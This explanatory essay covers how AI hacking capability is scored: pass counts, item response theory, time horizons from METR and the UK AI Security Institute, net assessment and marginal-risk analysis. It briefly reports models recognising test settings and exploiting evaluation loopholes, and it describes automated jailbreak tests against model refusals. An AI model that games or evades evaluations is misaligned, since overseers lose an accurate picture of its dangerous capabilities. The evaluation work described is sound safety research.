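# Scoring AI dangerous capabilities against task difficulty and available defences

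## What a count of passed tests leaves out

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. AI companies and government institutes test new models for such abilities and often report a pass count, which is the number or share of a fixed set of tests that a model passes, with each test counting the same. A pass count leaves out other information needed to judge how much harm a capability could do, including how hard the tests were, what attackers could already do without the model, and how often existing defences would stop the attack. Evaluators have therefore tried relative scores, which compare a result with a difficulty scale, a baseline or an opponent. Most of this work concerns cybersecurity, and it has no common name or standard method.

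Two models that each pass six of ten hacking tests both score 60%, but the danger each poses depends on the defences of the network it attacks. Suppose the first model's six attacks all rely on flaws that software vendors fixed long ago, so they all fail on a network whose owner has installed the fixes. If the second model's six attacks still work on that network, the owner has far more reason to worry about the second model. For a small clinic that last updated its server three years ago, though, the two models may be about equally dangerous.

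### How a capability test works

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, divide a capability test into a task, a set of inputs, a system under test, criteria for a good result, and a metric, which is a function that turns results into a number. The system under test is a particular version of a model with particular tools and a particular computation budget. Some evaluations also include a reference point for comparison.

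Evaluators usually test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator sets up a small computer system with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of text, the flag, where only a successful intruder could read it. The model gets some tools and passes if it returns the flag. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) groups these exercises with practical exploitation tests and lists them separately from question-and-answer tests, which cover knowledge of subjects such as cryptography, malware and defensive strategy.

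People like pass counts for practical reasons. A program can check a flag, so nobody has to pay an expert to judge the answer. Evaluators can run the same ten tests on next month's model and put both results in one table. A company that has promised stronger protections above some level of capability also needs a result it can compute the same way every time. Carro and colleagues grant that ranking systems by a single number is "easy and actionable", but add that understanding when and why models fail is often much more important.

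A count of passed tests doesn't show which tests a model passed or how hard they were. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current abilities as "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. Two models can therefore each pass six tests out of ten but pass different ones. A score of 60% on one set of tests also has no fixed relation to 60% on another. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in the review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), gives an agent an input that triggers a bug and asks it to build a working exploit. Its 898 cases include the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Passing half of them would mean something very different from passing half of a set of beginners' puzzles. The review defines a "cyber-capable" model by the tasks it can perform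 and states explicitly that the label is not a claim about downstream harm.

The count also depends on what surrounds the model. Evaluators usually give a model a scaffold, software that provides tools and breaks the work into steps. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine weaknesses in a target and had a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) look for them. With a full, partly handcrafted pipeline around the model, the system found all nine. Without the handcrafted parts, the same model found two if citing the right line of source code was enough, and none if the finding had to produce a crash. Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test protocol together. That seems right, and it means that a pass count attributed to "the model" reflects all three.

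The tests also leave out parts of a real intrusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, describes capture-the-flag challenges that run in an isolated sandbox with no outgoing network connection. These challenges don't test persistence (keeping a foothold once inside), the discovery of new vulnerabilities at scale, or operations against hardened real-world targets, whose owners have closed the known gaps. The report treats a strong score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model would help real attackers. A strong score probably isn't necessary, though, because a model could do badly at finding flags and still help a criminal a good deal, for instance by writing persuasive phishing emails.

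A pass count can be too high or too low, so simply lowering it doesn't correct it. Testing in a sandbox without defenders makes the attacker look more capable, but the Beam report also predicts that a stronger scaffold would raise its scores. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

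### What a score can be relative to

One remedy is to report how hard the tasks were. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends that an evaluation's difficulty be clear and, ideally, open to inspection by other researchers. The most common measure of difficulty is the time a skilled human would need, which is used to calculate a model's "time horizon". Difficulty helps measure a model's skill, but on its own it is a poor measure of danger. An exploit that would take an expert a month may target software that nobody runs, while a guessed password can give an attacker access to a water utility's systems.

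A second comparison is with the baseline, which is what an attacker can already achieve without the model being assessed. The improvement over that baseline is called uplift. A closely related term, "marginal risk", means the risk a model adds to that already created by existing tools, given existing defences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* roughly makes this comparison by placing Beam in line with comparable open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). This is useful for deciding whether to release Beam but much less useful for judging whether the world is getting more dangerous, since each model in a long series can be in line with its peers while capability rises across the series.

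The remaining comparison is with defences, and it measures how often a particular attack succeeds against a particular defender. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents both attacked and defended, with offensive and defensive agents performing comparably under operational constraints. Such a result applies only to the opponent in the contest, because the same attacker would score lower against a better defender.

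A model can score high on one of these comparisons and low on another, so a score on one can't substitute for the others. A model might solve very hard tasks, far exceed what attackers can use today, and still fail against a network with competent staff. Or it might do only what a moderately skilled criminal can already do, and still succeed against targets that have never had meaningful defences.

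### Safeguards on the model and defences in the world

The word "mitigation" often covers two different kinds of protection. Developer safeguards are measures the developer applies to the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use and limiting who has access. Outside defences are measures the attack itself must overcome, such as patching, intrusion detection and trained staff, or, in biology, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

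Capability tests often switch off the developer's safeguards and omit outside defences. Evaluators have a good reason to switch off the safeguards: if a model refuses every hacking task, they can't learn what it could do for someone who got around the refusals or stole the model. They omit outside defences mostly for cost and convenience, because a realistic defended network is expensive to build and a human security team is expensive to hire. The resulting number describes what a model can do when neither it nor its target is protected, which is a legitimate thing to measure. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) calls this "raw capability potential" and separates it from a system's safeguards and from the social setting in which people use it.

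The developer's safeguards and outside defences also fail differently. A developer can tighten a filter for every user overnight, but a publicly known way around it can undo that just as quickly. Outside defences belong to many thousands of separate organisations, most of which will never contact the developer. If the model's weights leak, the developer's filters and access limits no longer apply, but patched servers stay patched. Even if the model refuses every harmful request, networks remain exposed to attacks by other models. A score that combines the two would hide which one is providing the protection.

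Tests of developer safeguards can also mislead, by making a model look easier to misuse than it is. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automatically generated attacks on each model to get past its refusals, and had a language model judge the outcomes. The judge rated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of attacks, but people who checked the outputs by hand found no actionable harmful content. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, by contrast, the rate of effective harm was 45.8%.

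### Net assessment

Defence analysts had the same problem when they counted tanks and bombers. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall, a RAND Corporation analyst who later directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argued that one can estimate a country's military power only relative to that of another country or alliance. He wrote that most attempts to measure it were "mere tabulations of forces", which left readers to guess how a battle would go. When Germany attacked in 1940, for example, the two sides had roughly equal forces and equipment, yet the result was a quick German victory rather than a stalemate.

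According to Marshall, a serious estimate needs descriptions of one's own forces and the opponent's, and a method of calculating how engagements would turn out in specified circumstances. The usual hacking test describes only the attacker.

Bracken (2006) explains in *Net Assessment* that "net" is meant as in "net profit". A business subtracts costs from revenue, and a net assessment considers both sides' actions to reach one overall judgement. His example of what goes wrong otherwise is that RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they didn't know that Soviet long-range bombers had unreliable engines and that few could have reached the United States. Only a small circle in the intelligence agencies knew this.

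Even an accurate inventory depends on what one chooses to count. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, gives two correct ratios for the strategic nuclear balance in 1970. The Soviet Union had 1.1 times as many launchers (missiles and heavy bombers) as the United States, but the United States had 2.7 times as many warheads on its launchers. Someone evaluating a hacking model faces a similar choice between counting the tests it passed and counting the distinct attack techniques it mastered.

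Marshall's own definition, from a 1972 memorandum that Watts reproduces, describes "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. The comparison covers doctrine, training, logistics and even purchasing practices, and is meant to find areas of comparative advantage. Practitioners call such differences between the sides asymmetries. An obvious candidate in hacking is that an attacker needs one way in while a defender has to close them all. Corsi and colleagues argue similarly that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than comprehensive defence. *Cybersecurity AI* counters that claims of inherent attacker advantage have no empirical support so far. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a contest between agents leaves out much of the burden that Corsi and colleagues have in mind, which comes from organisations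 having to cooperate across many systems.

Opponents also adapt. Watts recounts tests of an American air-to-air missile, the AMRAAM, with around 1,200 valid trials. Pilots on the opposing side worked out the missile's range from unclassified sources and used their warning receivers to tell when a radar was tracking them. Then they turned hard to stay out of the missile's reach. The analysts found that the pilots' awareness of the situation, which no list of aircraft and missiles would have included, was by far the strongest influence on who won.

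A good deal of this carries over to scoring AI systems:

- The attacker and the defender belong in one analysis, since neither has a strength independent of the other.
- Counts remain useful as inputs. Marshall allowed as much, and his office reported weighted force ratios for Europe in 1978. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, who is critical of "bean counters", notes that states with larger forces have still tended to win most of their wars.
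- Totals can hide the point that matters. Skypek adds that in 1940 the Allies had more forces overall and fewer in the sector where the Germans broke through.
- There may be no single ranking. Marshall doubted that military power is transitive: if A is stronger than B, and B than C, it doesn't follow that A is stronger than C. One hacking model may likewise do better against old office networks and worse against cloud services, and then the question of which is "more capable" has no answer until someone names the target.

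Other parts of net assessment carry over badly. It never had a formula. Watts reports that Marshall refused to turn it into a method that his staff could apply mechanically, and compared each assessment to writing a doctoral dissertation. In 1976 he circulated an outline (the basic assessment, trends and asymmetries, key uncertainties, emerging problems or opportunities), but it contained no procedure for reaching a result. Bracken names scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgement as the main tools, and says that game theory never proved all that useful. Two good analysts could presumably study the same balance and disagree, with no way to settle who was right. An AI developer with a release date needs a faster and more repeatable method.

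Marshall's assessments also had a different purpose. He meant them to be diagnostic, and his definition excludes recommendations on how large forces should be. An AI capability score feeds directly into a decision, because developers commit to stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold. An AI evaluator also has to consider a great many attackers and defenders in the few months before the next model arrives, whereas the Pentagon's office compared a small number of states over decades.

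Hardly any AI evaluations are called net assessments, and the resemblance comes more from similar reasoning than from one having developed out of the other. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Pentagon later restored the office with a smaller budget.

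### From a capability to an amount of harm

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers must invest, relative to defenders, to succeed. The idea comes from international relations, where scholars use it to assess how likely states are to go to war. The balance can differ between fields of conflict.

To get from a balance of this kind to an amount of harm, one needs at least a short chain of quantities:

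$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success against the defence} \times \text{harm per success}$$

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year on well-patched networks with each of the two models that passed six of ten tests, and each successful attack causes a $20,000 loss (the figures for attacks, losses and success rates are invented). The first model succeeds only where someone forgot to patch a machine, say 0.1% of the time, which gives one success and $20,000 of harm. The second succeeds 5% of the time, which gives 50 successes and $1 million of harm. The calculation doesn't use the 60% pass rate. A capability test helps estimate mainly the chance of success, and only as far as its targets resemble real ones.

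The model can change the other quantities too. If it makes attacks cheap, more people will attempt them, and if it helps intruders move further inside a network, each success will do more harm. Developer safeguards mostly reduce the number of attempts that get the model's help. Outside defences reduce the chance of success and, through measures such as backups, the harm. Full risk models split each quantity into many smaller ones and attach an uncertainty to every estimate.

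Averages can mislead, because well-defended targets are often the ones where a successful attack would do the most harm. Suppose 100 attacks on small firms succeed 10% of the time, with a loss of $10,000 per success, and 100 attacks on banks succeed 1% of the time, with a loss of $1 million per success. Ten attacks on small firms and one on a bank succeed, for a total loss of $1.1 million. Multiplying the 200 attempts by the average success rate (5.5%) and the average loss ($505,000) gives about $5.6 million, roughly five times the actual total. Multiplying attempts, success rate and harm per success gives the right total only if it is done separately for each kind of target, or if harm per success is averaged over only the attacks that succeed.

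## Difficulty measured in human working time: the UK institute's cyber tests

A pass count gives every task the same weight, so an obvious repair is to score a model against how hard the tasks were. Item response theory is a statistical model that places test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. Psychologists developed it for testing people, and exams that adapt their questions to each candidate rely on it. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, each AI model has one number for ability, each task has one number for difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

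$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance on a task of difficulty −1, a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 1, and a 12% chance on a task of difficulty 3. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change these predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. Nobody observes abilities and difficulties directly, so a program searches for the values that would make the recorded passes and failures most likely.

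### What the scale adds to a pass count

When all AI models attempt the same tasks equally often, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as the pass count does. A model's best-fitting ability is the one at which its expected number of passes equals its actual number, so it makes no difference which tasks it passed. A model that solves the three hardest tasks and fails three easy ones gets the same ability estimate as a model that does the reverse.

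The benefit is that tasks and models share a scale. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents on 250 defensive tasks, with four attempts per task. Each task required the agent to find and repair planted weaknesses in real software without hints about what or where they were. The fitted abilities necessarily followed the agents' average pass rates. But the fit also showed that 66 tasks (48 to 78, allowing for uncertainty) had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, which means that even this agent should solve them less than half the time. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five.

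Unlike a pass rate alone, these figures can be used to predict results on other tasks. The top and bottom groups are about 1.5 units apart, so on a harder task that the top group solves half the time, the bottom group should succeed about 18% of the time. The ability estimates reflect safeguards as well as skill, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocked it. An agent with strict developer safeguards would therefore look less able.

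A shared scale also makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose one model passes 60% of a set of tasks that are all of difficulty −1, and another passes 60% of a set that are all of difficulty 1. Their estimated abilities are about −0.6 and 1.4. The second model should pass 92% of the easier set, while the first should pass only 17% of the harder one. The comparison works only if the two sets are linked, usually by other models that attempted tasks from both.

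Tests can be linked even when many results are missing. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) linked tests of software engineering, machine learning, office work and hacking with results for only 51% of the possible pairs of AI model and task. When they discarded half of those results and refitted their statistical model, the difficulty ranking of the tasks barely changed (a correlation of 0.97 with the original).

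Liu and colleagues used a version with a second number for each task, its discrimination, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Under this version, models can rank differently by ability than by number of tasks passed. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if they fail on tasks with different discrimination. They think average scores and ability estimates rest on different theories of what capability is, neither strictly better, and want evaluators to state which theory they use. A practical drawback is that a model's ability estimate can change when other models join the pool, because the program estimates discrimination from whichever models took the test.

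Describing each model by a single ability also relies on the same tasks being hard for every model, which is only roughly true. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved in four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

### From difficulty to hours

A difficulty of 3 means nothing to a minister or to the head of security at a hospital. A time horizon replaces it with the time that a skilled human would need for the task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in 2025 for software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, state METR's original formula as

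$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $\alpha$ depends on the model's ability, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. This is the Rasch formula with $\beta \log_2 t$ in the place of difficulty, except that METR also let the slope differ between models. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side equals zero, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

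Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than 8 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1.6 hours:

$$8 \div 2^{\,1.39/0.6} \approx 1.6$$

The same model can thus have a horizon of eight hours at 50% success and an hour and a half at 80%, so comparing one organisation's 50% figure with another's 80% figure could be wrong by a factor of five. The conversion also depends on the slope. With a slope of 1.2, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.6 hours.

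The success rate that matters depends on the attack. A criminal who can try the same trick on thousands of companies may do well with a model that works one time in ten, but an intrusion that a single mistake would ruin needs a much more reliable model. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a simpler scheme that leaves the choice of success rate open. Irregular sorts its tests into difficulty levels, plots the success rate at each level, and finds the level where the curve crosses a chosen threshold, for example 10%. This doesn't require human working times or any assumption about the shape of the curve. Irregular leaves the question of which level would be dangerous to separate work, because the answer depends on the threat.

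A model with an 80% horizon can probably solve about four fifths of tasks of that length and will mostly fail the others however often it tries, rather than succeeding four times out of five on every task. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. On *CWE-bench*, GPT-6 Astra similarly passed all four attempts or failed all four on 206 of the 250 tasks. If this pattern holds, an attacker would gain less from retrying against one target than from moving on to another.

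### The institute's series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, applies the method to computer attacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, uses its "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. It allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. It reports each model's horizon at 80% reliability, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

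AISI also sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience they call for. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for 70 tasks out of a full suite of 96:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | about 1–3 years in security | 25 |
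| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The time horizon is based only on the hours a task takes, not the years of experience it requires. A job might take ten minutes, but only for someone who has spent ten years learning how to do it, while a novice could spend a week on routine work.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. At the revised rate, the horizon grows to 5.9 times its length in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the earlier rate. To check whether a single model was responsible for the faster estimate, AISI left out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

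Two models then exceeded both trends. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six suite tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI wrote that it couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also couldn't tell by how much the models had beaten the trend, because the formula needs failures to locate the point at which success drops to 80%. If a model passes nearly everything, a horizon of two days fits the results about as well as one of two months. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, but the vertical axis of AISI's chart runs to four days, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, so the upper part of the chart is extrapolation.

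Six long tasks would be too few even without this ceiling. A model that could solve 80% of all possible eight-hour hacking tasks would still solve all six in a random sample about a quarter of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). A perfect result on six tasks is therefore quite weak evidence that the 80% horizon is much longer than eight hours, although it makes a horizon of one or two hours look unlikely.

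The token limit has a large effect on the numbers. AISI keeps it low because without it success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. Its tests on simulated networks allow up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many. AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets. If so, the published trend probably understates how fast capability has grown for attackers who can pay for more tokens, the kind governments should worry about most.

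#### Other measurements of the same trend

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a study, earlier than AISI's, that fitted item response curves to five sets of hacking tests. That study estimated a doubling time of roughly 5 months and a best 50% horizon of 6 minutes in mid-2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, which worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

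The studies largely agree on how fast the horizon has grown recently but disagree widely on how long it is. At Peters's doubling time, a horizon of 6 minutes in June 2025 would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Some of the gap could be real acceleration, but most of it probably comes from differences in method. Peters gave each model a single attempt and relied heavily on "first blood" times from hacking competitions, which are the times the fastest teams took to solve each puzzle. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that these times are shorter than a typical expert's and could be a significant reason his horizons were so low.

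AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is some evidence that the pace isn't a quirk of AISI's own tasks. But the two sets of results are not fully independent, because AISI and METR test many of the same models and use the same method, so an error in the method would affect both.

#### After the ceiling

AISI's July 2026 follow-up reports average success rates on the 70 tasks, and uses them to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It doesn't extend the horizon series. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as the leading closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

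A lag in months is also a relative score, with older models as the reference point. It avoids some of the problems with human times, because evaluators can see that two models do equally well on a task without knowing how long it takes a person. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four or five months corresponds to a horizon roughly half as long. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump of spring 2026. The suite also can't measure the lag for much longer, because the best closed models have nearly exhausted it.

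Harder tests exist, such as FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, which leaves room to measure better models. AISI has put more effort into large simulated networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run. That is strong evidence of continued progress since the spring, but it comes from a single network and doesn't give a doubling time.

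### Whether human time measures difficulty

A horizon is only as reliable as the human times used to calculate it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate instead. Just under two thirds of the times for AISI's hacking suite are estimates, and AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

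How much this matters depends on whether the errors grow with the length of the task. If experts overestimate every task by the same factor, all horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected. If they overestimate long tasks by more, the doubling time looks too short. Suppose the estimates for 15-minute tasks are accurate but the tasks listed at 12 hours really take 6. Progress from the short tasks to the long ones would then look like 5.6 doublings when it was really 4.6, and a true doubling time of 5.7 months would appear as 4.7. Correcting an error of this size wouldn't turn fast progress into slow progress, but the error is larger than the range AISI found by leaving out single models.

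Counting only successful attempts causes a different error. If half the experts give up on a task and the other half finish in three hours, it is recorded as a three-hour task, although most people would call it harder than one that everybody finishes in three hours.

A more basic worry is that models, as AISI acknowledges, struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard. Human working time also combines at least two kinds of difficulty. A ten-hour task could consist of a hundred routine steps, or it could depend on one idea that most experts need ten hours to find. A person needs days to read a huge program mainly because people read slowly, and models don't. A suite with many such tasks would make models look impressive in human hours without showing that they can find the kind of idea that takes an expert ten hours.

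Liu and colleagues found that human time predicts difficulty for models well on METR's software tasks. A straight line between the fitted difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation, with each unit of difficulty corresponding to 2.26 times as much human time. When they used that line to predict human times on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions, it accounted for 45%. It's unclear how much the drop matters. Poor human data may explain part of it, since Cybench's human times are the fastest-team times that Peters came to distrust, and 92.3% of the predictions still fell between half and twice the recorded time. But Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model solved, so the check didn't cover the hardest tasks.

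The most careful criticism so far is Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 paper, which reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. They found it close to a straight line except for a nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

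They distinguish two properties that a horizon needs. Predictiveness means that human time helps predict whether a model will succeed, and comparability means that equal jumps on the chart represent equal gains in ability. METR's suite is predictive overall but fails on comparability in the flat stretch. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results.

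A flat stretch like this can distort forecasts. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take more than 15 months at AISI's pace, but a model could cross a flat stretch of that length with one modest improvement. A doubling time measured while models were crossing it would overstate the pace of later progress. Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks, and hacking tasks may not have the same flat stretch in the same place. If they do, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would lie inside it, so the same check would be worth running on AISI's data.

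The formula doesn't produce the exponential growth, because release dates play no part in fitting the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth. When they plotted the models' fitted abilities in place of the horizons and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR may therefore have tracked ability quite accurately but expressed it in somewhat misleading minutes.

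Their warning about longer tasks is harder to dismiss. The roughly straight relationship may not continue beyond the longest tasks now available, about 30 hours for METR and 12 for AISI. Past that point, another doubling of task length could be very easy or very hard for models, and a line fitted to the shorter tasks wouldn't show which.

Jo and Wilson point out that item response theory treats a failure as partly bad luck, unrelated to ability, whereas models often fail for systematic reasons, such as the wording of the task, the settings or the surrounding instructions. Fitting better curves can't fix this. AISI's fixed set-up keeps some of these factors constant, so the models it tests can be compared with each other, but the resulting hours wouldn't necessarily apply to a criminal using the same model with different tools.

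### A long task can be an undefended one

A time horizon doesn't account for defences. AISI's narrow tasks are self-contained exercises, and AISI states that its results don't show how these abilities translate against defended, real-world systems. An eight-hour task may involve reverse-engineering an obscure program on one's own machine, where no one is watching and mistakes have no consequences. Breaking into a monitored network would sit at the same point on the scale if it also took an expert eight hours, even though much of that time could go to waiting and covering tracks, and one careless command could end the attempt.

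METR's method also leaves out how long the model takes, recording only whether it succeeded. This hardly matters in an exercise, but a security team needs time to notice an intruder and respond. An attack that a person would spread over a working day gives the team far more time than one that a model finishes in twenty minutes, so two models with identical horizons could leave a defender with very different chances to respond.

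RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that tests of attack alone, such as capture-the-flag exercises, don't measure how much AI models help defenders. If the same models let a company find and fix its weaknesses twice as fast, doubling the attackers' time horizon might not double the danger, or even increase it.

Evaluators could try to account for defences by timing experts against the same target with and without a defence. The difference would show how much working time that particular defence adds for an attacker. This would work for weak and moderate defences, but human times come from people who finish the task, so a defence that stops every expert produces no time. Evaluators would have to guess a number or drop the task, and the scale could not measure the defences that are good enough to rely on.

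## Gain over what attackers already have: severity ratings and human trials

A model with a long time horizon may still add little danger if criminals already have tools that do the same job. Marginal risk is only the risk a model adds beyond those existing tools. Much of the early debate about marginal risk concerned open-weight models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it has to work out the marginal risk before releasing them.

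### Six steps to a marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for such an analysis, which they based on threat modelling in computer security:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry out the misuse, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, whether technical (spam filters) or legal (laws against distributing certain images).
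4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, considering those existing risks and defences.
5. Assess how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, with new defences or changes to old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The analyst also has to choose a reference point, such as the world as it is or a hypothetical world in which the developer offers the same model only through its own servers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that this closed release would be safe, because a company's filters can fail too.

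Existing defences often make a risk smaller than it first looks. Email filters, for example, catch many phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. But defences can run out of capacity. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which may overwhelm the police who investigate it.

An example with invented figures shows why the fifth step matters. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year against a group of firms, 2% succeed, and each success costs $20,000, so the yearly loss is $400,000. A new model then makes attacks cheaper, and the number of attempts triples. If the firms' defences still stop 98% of attempts, the loss rises to $1.2 million, so the marginal risk is $800,000 a year. If the firms add a check that halves the success rate, the loss is $600,000 and the marginal risk is only $200,000. An analyst who ignored this response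 would overstate the added harm fourfold, while one who assumed it would greatly understate the added harm to firms that never installed the check.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for automated vulnerability detection, or using software to find flaws in other software. Attackers had tools for this long before language models, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders can run the same tools first, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they expected language models to help defenders as well. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

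They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent. People could already make these with Photoshop, but now they could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run the fine-tuned model on a phone. There were documented victims, and the plausible defences were weak.

The verdict on hacking dates from February 2024 and is now out of date. It rested partly on a lack of evidence of misuse, which is fairly weak support because criminals rarely publish their methods. Kapoor and colleagues also said it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not dramatically change the offence-defence balance. The last assumption is no longer safe, given the growth AISI has measured since late 2024.

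Few analyses are this explicit. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. An incomplete study can still be sound, but it doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete analysis covers only known kinds of risk and doesn't show how to weigh the added risk against a model's benefits.

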